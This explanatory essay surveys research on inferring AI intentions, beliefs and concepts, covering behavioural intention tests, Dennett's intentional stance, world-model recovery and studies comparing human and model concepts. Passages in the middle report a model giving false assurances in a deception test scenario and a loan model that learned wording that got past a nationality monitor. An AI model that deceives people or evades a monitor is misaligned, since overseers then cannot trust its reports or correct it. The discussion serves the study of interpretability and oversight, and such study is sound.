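Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, and no one of these reasons would be enough alone. If she were guaranteed only the tax deduction, giving would still be better than keeping the money. Ward and colleagues therefore count several outcomes as intended together if guaranteeing all of them would make keeping the money just as good, and guaranteeing fewer would not. This excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives but doesn't care about. They also exclude results that come about by luck. A spy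 who signals to submarines to send them into a minefield doesn't intentionally cause a submarine to enter it if the signal never arrives and the submarine happens to go there anyway.

### The definition in a causal model

The formal version uses a *structural causal influence model*, a diagram of variables with arrows showing what affects what. One variable is the agent's decision, some are utilities, which the agent tries to maximize, and the rest describe the world. Every variable except the decision depends in a fixed way on the variables with arrows into it and on a random input from outside. A *setting* assigns a value to every random input. A *policy* π specifies what the agent does given what it observes. The policy and the setting together determine the value of every variable.

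Suppose the agent follows π and could have followed π̂ instead. Let Y be a set of variables and W the settings in which someone guarantees their outcomes. The central condition is

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U with Y fixed as under π in W]

U is the agent's total utility. The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy, π. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the variables in Y took the values π would have given them in the settings W. When the condition holds, securing those outcomes is enough to explain why the agent preferred π. Y and W must also be minimal, meaning that removing any variable or setting would make the condition fail. An agent intends an outcome in a given setting if some minimal Y and W that meet the condition include the outcome and the setting, respectively.

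Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a program that recommends videos and gets a utility of 1 if the user watches. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and watches any video that matches this preference or is addictive. If the program always shows addictive videos, its expected utility is 1. If it always showed comedy, its expected utility would be 0.5, because users who prefer drama would leave. If those users were guaranteed to watch anyway, showing comedy would also have an expected utility of 1, so the condition holds. For this comparison, W needs to contain only the setting in which the user prefers drama. A comparison with always showing drama covers the setting in which the user prefers comedy. The program therefore intends both kinds of user to watch.

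The variables and probabilities in the diagram are the agent's own. Ward and colleagues call intention defined this way *subjective intention*. They prove that if an agent subjectively intends an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model, so an agent can't intend what it believes it can't affect. The outcome must also lie on a path from the decision to some utility.

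The definition does not require anyone else to have names for the variables. Relabelling every variable with a random string would leave the intentions unchanged. This is a strong reason to think that an intention framed in foreign concepts is still an intention. But the definition assumes that the agent has a causal model and a utility function, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far this is true of language models.

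### Inferring intentions from behaviour

A real system's causal model is hard to examine, so Ward and colleagues also define *behavioural intention*. Observers change the environment to guarantee an outcome, then see whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller set of guaranteed outcomes would have made it change, the agent behaviourally intended the outcome. The observers don't need to know the agent's utilities.

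The two kinds of intention coincide under two assumptions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility after every possible change to the environment. It must also break ties against π, choosing π over an alternative only if π is strictly better.

To prove this, suppose fixing some outcomes makes the agent switch from π to π̂. Since the agent is optimal, π̂ must be at least as good as π once the outcomes are fixed. Fixing them doesn't change the value of π, because they are fixed at the values π would have produced anyway. So π̂ with the outcomes fixed is at least as good as π was originally, which is the condition for subjective intention. Conversely, suppose that condition holds. Then an optimal agent must switch if π̂ with the outcomes fixed is strictly better, and the rule about ties makes it switch if they are equally good.

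The theorem applies both definitions to a single causal model. In practice, observers use their own model to choose which outcomes to guarantee. Ward and colleagues say that the test assumes a model shared by observer and agent, but this assumption fails when the observer and agent have different ontologies.

Ward and colleagues use the example of Louis, a standard case in the philosophy of action, to show how an observer can misread an agent's intention when their models differ. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis's model has separate variables for his uncle's death and the pedestrian's, whereas an accurate model has one variable for both. An observer with the accurate model might reason that Louis intended this death because he would have stayed at home if his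 uncle's death had been guaranteed. But Louis had no wish to run anyone over and didn't know who the man was. Ward and colleagues conclude that he did not intentionally kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

The observer in this story goes wrong by knowing more than Louis. People studying a machine with unfamiliar concepts may have the opposite problem, missing a distinction the machine makes or separating things it groups together.

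### Early trials of the behavioural test

Ward and colleagues applied their test to *CoinRun*, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. The agent is usually trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and researchers found in 2022 that the trained agent ran to the end even when the coin was elsewhere. Ward and colleagues put the coin directly in front of the agent, so that it was almost certain to get it, and the agent still ran to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped running to the end when the coin was put in front of it, so it passed the test for intending to get the coin.

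In principle, one should also check that no smaller set of outcomes would be enough, but Ward and colleagues say this is infeasible in practice. The changes they describe moved the coin but did not replace it with something similar. From these changes we can tell that the second agent was not just aiming for the end of the level, but we can't tell whether it was aiming for coins or for anything small and round.

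Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, the model recommended aspirin. They take this as evidence that the model had intended the user to get help. In another trial, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple".

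In one trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the request added that the user already knew how to make that explosive, and so named it in English. Taken literally, the definition has the awkward implication that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, because its behaviour changed once that knowledge was guaranteed.

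Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with the explosive until the new sentence named it. It would then resemble Louis, and would not have intended to teach anyone to make explosives. Alternatively, it may have known from the start what the text was about, and the explicit mention may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, it may have intended the first translation as instruction.

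The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the subject, so either could explain the refusal. Researchers could test whether the guarantee mattered by naming the explosive without saying that the user knows how to make it. If the model still refused, the guarantee would not explain the refusal. This control wouldn't decide between the two readings, though, because under both of them the mention of the explosive causes the refusal. To decide, researchers would need evidence of whether the model had registered the subject while translating.

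### Coins and brass buttons

An invented case makes it easier to see how a foreign category affects the behavioural test. An agent has a category of its own that covers coins and brass buttons. It gains 1 point if it ends up with at least one item from that category, and further items add nothing. It loses 0.1 points for fetching a coin and 0.05 for fetching a button. The observer thinks in terms of coins and doesn't suspect that buttons matter.

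| Situation | Stay put | Fetch the coin | Fetch the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin is within reach | 0 | 0.9 | not available |
| The agent will get a coin whatever it does | 1 | 0.9 | not available |
| A coin and a button are within reach | 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

At first the agent fetches the coin. When the observer guarantees a coin, the agent stays where it is, because 1 is more than 0.9. It therefore meets the behavioural test for having intended to get the coin, and the observer concludes that it wants coins. Then someone drops a brass button nearby, and the agent takes the button and ignores the coin. An agent that wanted only coins would have lost 0.05 by doing that.

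The agent acted consistently on one intention throughout, but the observer described it wrongly. If the agent can tell coins from buttons, it did intend to get the coin on the first occasion, but only as a means of getting something in its category, and the observer mistook the means for the end. If the agent's model has no separate variable for coins, it is inaccurate even to say that it intended to get the coin, because it was only ever after an item in its category.

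The test still helped, and the observer could have used it more widely. Guaranteeing a button would also have made the agent stay put, while guaranteeing a steel washer would not have. The observer could learn roughly what the category covers by trying many objects, even without having a word for it. Such experiments can reveal more than watching can. If fetching a button carried a penalty of 0.15, the agent would choose a coin every time both were available, so an observer who only watched might never notice that it also valued buttons. But the observer has to think of trying a button, and the number of things to try is unlimited.

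### Aims as patterns that predict

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes the *intentional stance*, a method for predicting what a thing will do. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in great detail really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

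The intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and chess computers will do. It can also be applied to a lectern, which might seem to make aims too easy to attribute. We could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett replies that this prediction adds nothing, since everybody already knew the lectern would stay where it was.

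Dennett also holds that aims are real patterns in behaviour, whether or not an observer sees them. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move while ordering 500 shares. If they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern. People might likewise be able to compute everything a network does, number by number, and still miss the pattern in its behaviour because they lack the concept needed to recognise it.

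His discussion of the thermostat bears most directly on foreign concepts. We may say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but it has no concept of a room or of cold. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so we can properly say only that it "believes" some A is too F, where A and F are placeholders. As engineers give it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer interpretations fit, until a single one is "practically (but never in principle) dictated".

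So on Dennett's view, the aims of a machine with many links to the world should be fairly definite. But nothing ensures that the best-fitting interpretation will use human categories. For the agent in the last example, that interpretation uses the category "coin or brass button". In a world without brass buttons, "it wants coins" would predict the agent's behavior just as well. Dennett allows that two rival interpretations may be about equally good, with no further fact about which is right.

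Dennett argues that speaking forces people to be more specific than they were before they spoke, as when a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. If a language model describes its goal in a neat English sentence, the description may likewise be more exact than anything that guides the model's behaviour.

In practice, an interpretation made from the intentional stance can work well in familiar circumstances and fail in new ones, as "it wants coins" did when the button appeared. Dennett insists that a pattern in behaviour need not have a matching pattern inside the head. Judging whether a prediction will hold in new circumstances therefore requires knowing what produces the behaviour, and the intentional stance alone doesn't provide that knowledge.

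Ward and colleagues cite a 2022 warning by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan against humanising AI systems by saying that they "believe", "know" or "intend" things. They think a definition that can be tested on behaviour avoids the problem. Their definition makes "intend" precise but also very broad. A thermostat leaves the boiler off if the room is guaranteed to be warm, so it would count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a wide range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. Shanahan's warning still applies, because a reader who learns that a model "intended" something may infer deliberation, commitment or blame, which the test does not measure.

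Other critics, Rajcic and Søgaard, argued in 2025 that formal measures of goals falter when the goals are coarse or underspecified, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

### When both beliefs and goals are unknown

Predicting an agent from its beliefs and desires works best when one of the two is already known. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to infer the third. We can usually guess that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, so we can use its actions to infer its beliefs. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two could explain its actions.

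The agent that took the button illustrates this. It may value both coins and buttons, or it may value only coins and have mistaken the button for one. In the second case, if it was 96 per cent sure that the button was a coin, it expected 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.91 from fetching the button, against 0.9 from fetching the coin. It would therefore take the button in either case. As with the bridge-repairing machine, new information would help tell these apart. If the agent had made a mistake, it should switch to the coin when shown that the thing was a button.

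That remedy requires changing one belief without changing anything else, which is hard to do with language models. Smith and colleagues discuss a test scenario that casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. It may have been trying to deceive, or it may have been writing fiction. When told to stop role-playing, it almost always dropped the character. But when a different prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, getting it to say otherwise was very hard. Smith and colleagues think this prompt had really changed what Gemini believed about itself.

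A change to a prompt can thus alter a model's beliefs, invite it to play a part or give it a new instruction, and the reply may look the same in each case. This weakens the behavioural test too, since telling a model that an outcome is guaranteed may change more than its belief about that outcome. Conversation also provides little evidence of what a model believes. If a person says one thing and does another, we usually trust the action, but when a model that only talks contradicts itself, there is no separate action to show which statement it believes. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that also do things, such as writing and running code.

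It can be unclear whether a behaviour serves an aim. Smith and colleagues cite a model trained to assess loan applications, which was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this to hide something, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants without representing the monitor. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, given how narrow the training was, but say that someone would have to investigate.

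They note that human beliefs are somewhat indefinite too, and don't conclude that talk of beliefs is empty. A man who believes he left his keycard at home may have no settled belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, yet what he believes is clear enough. By the same reasoning, a machine's intention can be real and useful to know about even if no sentence captures it exactly. The lack of an exact description is a serious problem when the candidate descriptions predict different actions in a case that matters.

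The problem extends beyond language models. *Math for AI safety* states that one cannot recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone without further assumptions, because many pairings produce the same behaviour. Researchers have to supply those assumptions. For example, in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), a system learns to infer an agent's desires, beliefs and goals from its movements. The system chooses them from fixed lists, so it can never infer an aim that is missing from the lists. It also learns from a simulator that supplies the right answers, and it assumes that agents take roughly the shortest path to their goals.

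### Recovering an agent's model of the world

Observers who already know an agent's goals can learn a good deal about its model of the world. The theorem about competent agents that *Math for AI safety* describes comes from *General agents contain world models* by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025). They present their method as the missing third alongside planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning works out what to do from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from behaviour and a model, and their method works out the model from behaviour and a goal.

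The method poses either-or tasks. For example, an observer asks a robot to make a sticky door open either on at most k of n pushes or on more than k. The robot has to commit to one result, and a competent robot will choose the more likely one. By varying k and noting where the choice switches, the observer can estimate how often the door opens without looking inside the robot.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate. The agent must handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then

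|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

The error is at most 0.1 for a transition with probability 0.5, when the goals have 101 steps and the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent. The result is not very informative for rare events, where even a small error can be large relative to the true probability. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about these probabilities from the behaviour of agents that optimise only for the immediate result of their next action.

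They tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

Later work has adjusted the assumptions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent is less than optimal, no uniform guarantee can cover every possible goal, but success on a suitable subset of goals can certify particular parts of its world model. The original proof also requires the agent to see the full state of its environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

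These results help less with foreign concepts than they may appear to, because the observer describes every task using their own list of states and gets the answer in the same terms. Richens and colleagues contrast their method with probes, which require researchers to assume a set of categories in advance, but their method also requires a list of states before researchers can pose a task. If the list distinguishes an open door from a shut one, the observer learns how often the robot can expect the door to open, but not whether the robot thinks in terms of doors.

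The method also recovers the true behaviour of the environment, which the agent must have learned in some form, rather than the model the agent itself uses. Richens and colleagues show that the method would return the agent's own model if one assumed that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. That assumption is reasonable for a well-designed planner, but it presupposes part of what an interpreter wants to find out. And because the method requires known goals, it cannot reveal a hidden one.

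### Reading beliefs and goals from the inside

Since behaviour leaves so much open, researchers might look at a system's internal workings. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that they try to read the system's attitudes, such as belief and desire, as well as its concepts. Finding only that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active doesn't show whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

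The long-term goal is a *thought log*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. Chalmers takes the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who responded to Davidson's radical interpretation by giving the interpreter all the physical facts about a person as well as the person's behaviour. This is a thought experiment when applied to people, but researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about an artificial network.

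Chalmers allows for attitudes that our language can't express, and suggests that a log might need new notation to capture them, perhaps imperfectly. He also uses a broad notion of attitude that includes map-like representations and even the "goal" of a thermostat, partly to avoid disputes about whether machines have minds. Even if a machine's psychology doesn't work in terms of beliefs and desires, he argues, one principle should carry over because it is part of what the words mean: a system that wants something tends to do what it believes will bring it about. This principle fits Ward and colleagues' definition well, since neither depends on which concepts specify what the system wants. It would not satisfy Cappelen and Dever, who think some AI systems may have nothing like desires.

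Most theories, like Harding's conditions, explain what an internal state represents by what causes it, how the system uses it, or both. In the agent that collects coins and buttons, researchers might find a state that becomes active near either object and sends the agent to fetch it. They could describe the state's causes and effects before they had a word for its content.

Existing methods work much better for beliefs than for goals. In one experiment, researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when asked to name a tower in Rome, it didn't mention the Eiffel Tower, so the change was not quite like a new belief. Researchers can train probes for statements such as "there is a black piece on this square" because they know when those statements are true, but they have no such independent record of a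 system's goals. A sparse autoencoder may produce a feature that is active when a model flatters the user, but people can flatter without having flattery as a goal, and perhaps models can too. Models that reason in writing sometimes state their goals outright, but often incompletely or inaccurately.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* takes a step towards combining the two kinds of evidence by judging an agent's behaviour against the agent's internal beliefs as well as the true state of its surroundings. The beliefs matter because an agent that walks towards where it believes the exit to be is pursuing a goal, even if the exit is somewhere else.

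For the agent with its own category, a thought log might read "Goal: I have a ___". Filling the blank with "coin" would make the entry false. "Coin or brass button" would be better, but it might fail when the agent came across a medal. An invented word defined by the agent's internal state would make the entry true, but, as with "gloobish", no one could tell from it what the agent would do about the medal.

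## What comparisons of models with people and with one another have found

A log entry would be easier to write if the agent's categories were ones people already had. Researchers have looked for such matches by comparing networks with one another and with people. If networks built in different ways group things alike, something in the world or in their training must be leading them to the same categories. Those categories might still differ from ours, so the comparisons with people matter more for describing a machine's aims in ordinary words.

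### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption are two shadows of one scene, so networks that learn from either should represent the scene in similar ways.

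Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose networks have less room to differ. A larger network is more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one. Networks, especially larger ones, also tend to find simple ways to fit their data, which further limits the representations they are likely to learn. Huh and colleagues accept that a program that only predicts protein structures might do better with shortcuts of its own. They also suspect that some convergence reflects researchers' preference for systems that resemble people.

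They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ]

which is high when b makes a much more likely than usual. If every event had exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events shared either, pictures and captions would have the same probabilities of occurring together. Networks trained on either would then learn the same similarities. Real pictures and captions don't correspond so neatly. No caption records everything visible in a solar eclipse, and nobody can photograph a belief in free speech. Colours come closer to the ideal. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how often they occur together in images and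 others from language models, and all of them roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

To test the hypothesis on real networks, they took captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared vision models, which processed the pictures, with language models, which processed the captions. For each item i, let A(i) be the k other pictures whose activations are closest to its own in the vision model, and B(i) the k other captions closest to its own in the language model. The score is the average over all items of

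|A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

With k = 10, a picture of a lighthouse and its caption score 0.2 if two of the ten items closest to the picture are also among the ten closest to the caption. For the 1,024 pairs in the test, unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Language models that predicted text better had higher scores, but the highest score was 0.16, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

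### Tests of the hypothesis in 2026

Some of the reported similarity came from how it was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. Many measures give even unrelated networks a positive score when each list of activations is long and the sample is small, so wider networks look more alike. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

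Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, find the best match again, and repeat this many times. Let s be the original score and τ a threshold that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

so a perfect match still scores 1, and a match that chance could easily produce scores 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that uses the similarities between all pairs of items at once, the correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly match in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

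In a sample of 1,024 pictures, however, two models may share neighbours because the sample contains nothing closer. If it has only two cars, both models will probably put them together. With thousands of cars, a vision model may match a car with one photographed from the same angle, while a language model may match it with one of the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore enlarged the set to 15 million items. For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one.

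The size of the set alone does not explain the drop, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. When Koepke and colleagues made the number of neighbours 1 per cent of the set, the match between vision and language held steady as the set grew. So the two kinds of model agree on broad groups but arrange the members of each group differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words.

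Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the upward trend continued in newer language models. The match with vision models levelled off when they ranked the language models by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued when they ranked the models by how well they predicted text or handled common-sense questions.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues' neighbour score covers only nearby items and ignores exact distances, while their other measure, CKA, covers the whole set and depends on distances. The paper introduces a measure that covers the whole set but ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins all the items with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models share. More capable models shared more links,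 even after the correction. The trend flattened as the measure required the lengths of shared links to match more closely.

A month later, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this measure mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1. The tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88 per cent of the shared links.

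Shi and colleagues also found that correcting the score of the best match among many layers can by itself remove an upward trend. In one family of language models, this correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model. They consider it an open question whether models converge on the whole arrangement of items.

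These studies disagree about distances and the overall arrangement, but they all find some agreement between vision and language on broad groups. This supports the view that capable machines converge, because a network trained only on text and one trained only on images group roughly the same things together. The poor match within groups supports the rival view that a machine's senses shape its concepts. None of the scores tests for natural latents, since two models can share neighbours even if neither has a variable that meets the two conditions. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so some of the agreement may come from what people choose to record.

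### Odd-one-out judgements on everyday objects

To compare models with people, researchers need a task that both can do. A common task is picking the odd one out of three objects. Given a cat, a lion and a sofa, someone thinking of animals will pick the sofa, while someone thinking of homes will pick the lion.

With millions of such choices, researchers can work out which properties lie behind them. They give each object a list of numbers, one for each property, without deciding in advance what the properties are, and adjust the numbers until they predict the choices well. If xᵢ is the list for object i, the predicted probability that i and j belong together and k is the odd one out is

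exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [ exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ) ]

where xᵢ·xⱼ is large if both objects score highly on the same properties. Afterwards people look at the objects that score highest on each property and try to name it.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million such judgements on 1,854 objects from language models, some of which also process images. They summarised the choices with 66 properties that people could interpret. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gives "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern" as examples, and identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The properties drawn from the models' choices also corresponded well to activity in parts of the human brain that respond to particular kinds of things, such as faces and places.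 Du and colleagues conclude that the models' object concepts are fundamentally similar to human ones, though not identical.

The properties may look tidier than the models' own concepts are, because the method allows no negative numbers and pushes most numbers to zero. Researchers do this partly to make the properties easier to name.

A shared name can also hide a difference between a human concept and a machine's. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared 4.7 million human judgements with 20 million choices computed from the activations of VGG-16, an older network that classifies photographs. The similarities between objects derived from these two datasets correlated at 0.55. People relied mostly on what the objects were, whereas the network relied more on how they looked.

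The best-matched properties had a correlation of 0.80, but even close matches differed on some pictures. One property looked like "animal" for both people and the network, yet the network scored some pictures of animals very low on it and scored cages and mesh high. Perhaps the network was responding to things that often appear in photographs of animals. Mahner and colleagues also found many cases in which people and the network made the same choice based on different properties.

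People also disagree with one another on this task. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates that even the best possible predictor would match human choices only about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The language model LLaMA 3 70B scored below that upper limit. A model should therefore be compared with the range of human answers rather than a single answer.

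The result can also depend on how researchers question the model. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) measured the similarities between a language model's concepts in several ways. Similarities based on lists of features accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in human odd-one-out judgements, but those based on the model's direct ratings of pairs accounted for only 14 per cent. In people, different methods gave similar results.

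### Broad categories and fine distinctions

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a vision model's size and architecture had almost no effect on how well it matched human similarity judgements, while its training data and objective had a much larger effect. This suggested at the time that making vision models larger would not be enough to make them match people. The networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects.

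Researchers later tried to close the gap through training. People organise concepts in levels, from dogs up to animals and living things, and vision models captured this structure only in part. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes training one model to imitate human similarity judgements, then using it to retrain others. The retrained models came closer to people at several levels of abstraction and also performed better on unfamiliar kinds of image.

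Builders can therefore reduce a mismatch if people can supply the right judgements. People can easily do so for categories like dogs and sparrows, but it would be much harder for one like Cappelen and Dever's unnamed cause of early death, because nobody could say which cases belonged together.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) tries to explain the mismatch by a trade-off between compression and detail. Someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking near a playground may remember only a big scary dog near some children, which saves memory and keeps what matters most. The study compared language models' groupings with those from classic psychology experiments. The models' broad categories resembled people's, but their representations only weakly matched human ratings of typicality, such as the judgment that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. By the study's measures, the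 models also compressed more efficiently than people but lost finer distinctions in doing so.

The models may nonetheless have those distinctions. The researchers acknowledge that their measures don't capture every aspect of human abstraction, and a model whose representations fit typicality ratings poorly might still answer correctly if asked which of two birds is more typical.

A model's mistakes are another source of evidence. *Abstraction Alignment* (2024) compares them with a human hierarchy of concepts, in which oaks and maples, for instance, are both types of tree. If an image classifier gives a picture a 50 per cent chance of being an oak and a 45 per cent chance of being a maple, it gives a 95 per cent chance that the picture shows a tree, so its uncertainty fits the human hierarchy. If it split the probability between an oak and a lamp post, the uncertainty would disappear only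 at a much broader level, such as "tall object".

If many pictures produce the same strange confusion, the model may be using a category that the hierarchy lacks, though researchers would still have to work out what that category is. The method also can't detect such a category if it never causes confusion.

### Patterns that people do not see

Small changes to a picture, often too small for people to notice, can make a network misclassify it. Such pictures are called adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, challenged the view, held by many researchers at the time, that they were glitches.

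In one experiment, researchers altered pictures slightly so that a network put them in the wrong class. The network might now classify a picture as a cat even though it still looked like a dog to people. The researchers labeled each altered picture with its new class, which looked wrong to people, and trained a new network only on these pictures. That network then classified ordinary, unaltered pictures much better than chance. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that occur in real pictures of cats, although people don't see them.

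This is some of the clearest evidence that networks use categories people lack. Such a pattern is a concept by the definition used so far, because the network sorts pictures by it to make predictions. People have no everyday word for the pattern, but it isn't clearly alien, since researchers can measure it and produce it at will. It would be hard to find by testing a network on ordinary photographs, where the pattern and the visible cat usually occur together.

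Training can make networks rely less on such patterns, but odd inputs can affect language models as well as old image classifiers. In 2025, Hewitt and colleagues cited meaningless words that can make a language model behave oddly. These words are weaker evidence of foreign concepts than the 2019 experiment, because such a word may correspond to a useful pattern in text or may simply disrupt the model.

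### What a similarity score can show

A machine's concepts can score as highly similar to a person's and still have different boundaries. Suppose a person and a machine arrange 100 remarks in the same order from kindest to cruellest, with the same distances between them. Their neighbour score and CKA would both be 1. If the person calls the last 40 remarks cruel and the machine calls only the last 20 cruel, they disagree about 20 remarks, and no measure of the arrangement can detect that disagreement.

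Even when categories are compared directly, a summary figure may hide the cases that matter. If the bridge-repairing machine classifies 1,000 of its 10,000 states as repaired, ten of them wrongly, its classification has a correlation of 0.994 with people's. The machine would still cover the crack every time, even though this correlation is far above the 0.80 for Mahner and colleagues' best-matched properties.

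Low similarity scores can also mislead. If a vision model arranges cars by angle and a language model arranges them by make, the two will share few neighbours among the cars, even though both separate cars from everything else.

A model could score fairly well on a test of how closely it matches people by getting one broad distinction right. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) collected 9,880 odd-one-out choices on 40 words that were close in meaning but ranged from concrete to abstract. The models matched people significantly, but much of the match came from the difference between concrete and abstract words.

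Most of these comparisons use everyday objects, which tell us little about the concepts that matter most for a machine's aims. A picture usually shows whether something is a dog, but whether an act harmed someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Whether a statement was honest depends on what the speaker believed, and whether a patient consented depends on what the patient understood. A network could match people on all 1,854 objects without having to represent any of these.

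### Abstract concepts

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared language models with people on about 4,442 words, including some that don't name objects. The match was closest for features that don't involve the senses or movement, weaker for sensory features, and weakest for features related to movement. This suggests that text carries some parts of human concepts better than others.

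*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated two psychology experiments with 21 language models to test concepts such as justice, which nobody can see or touch. In the first, people and models listed whatever came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into four kinds: things people sense or do, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. For "justice", someone might mention a courtroom, anger at a wrong, or the word "law".

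The researchers then compared how often each kind of answer came up for each noun. The correlation between two separate groups of people, which serves as a ceiling, was about 0.97. The best model's answers correlated with people's at only 0.38, GPT-5.4's at 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's at about 0.26 each. Larger models did no better. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. The second experiment used different words and a different way of sorting the answers, and gave a similar result, with 0.37 for the best model and 0.92 for people.

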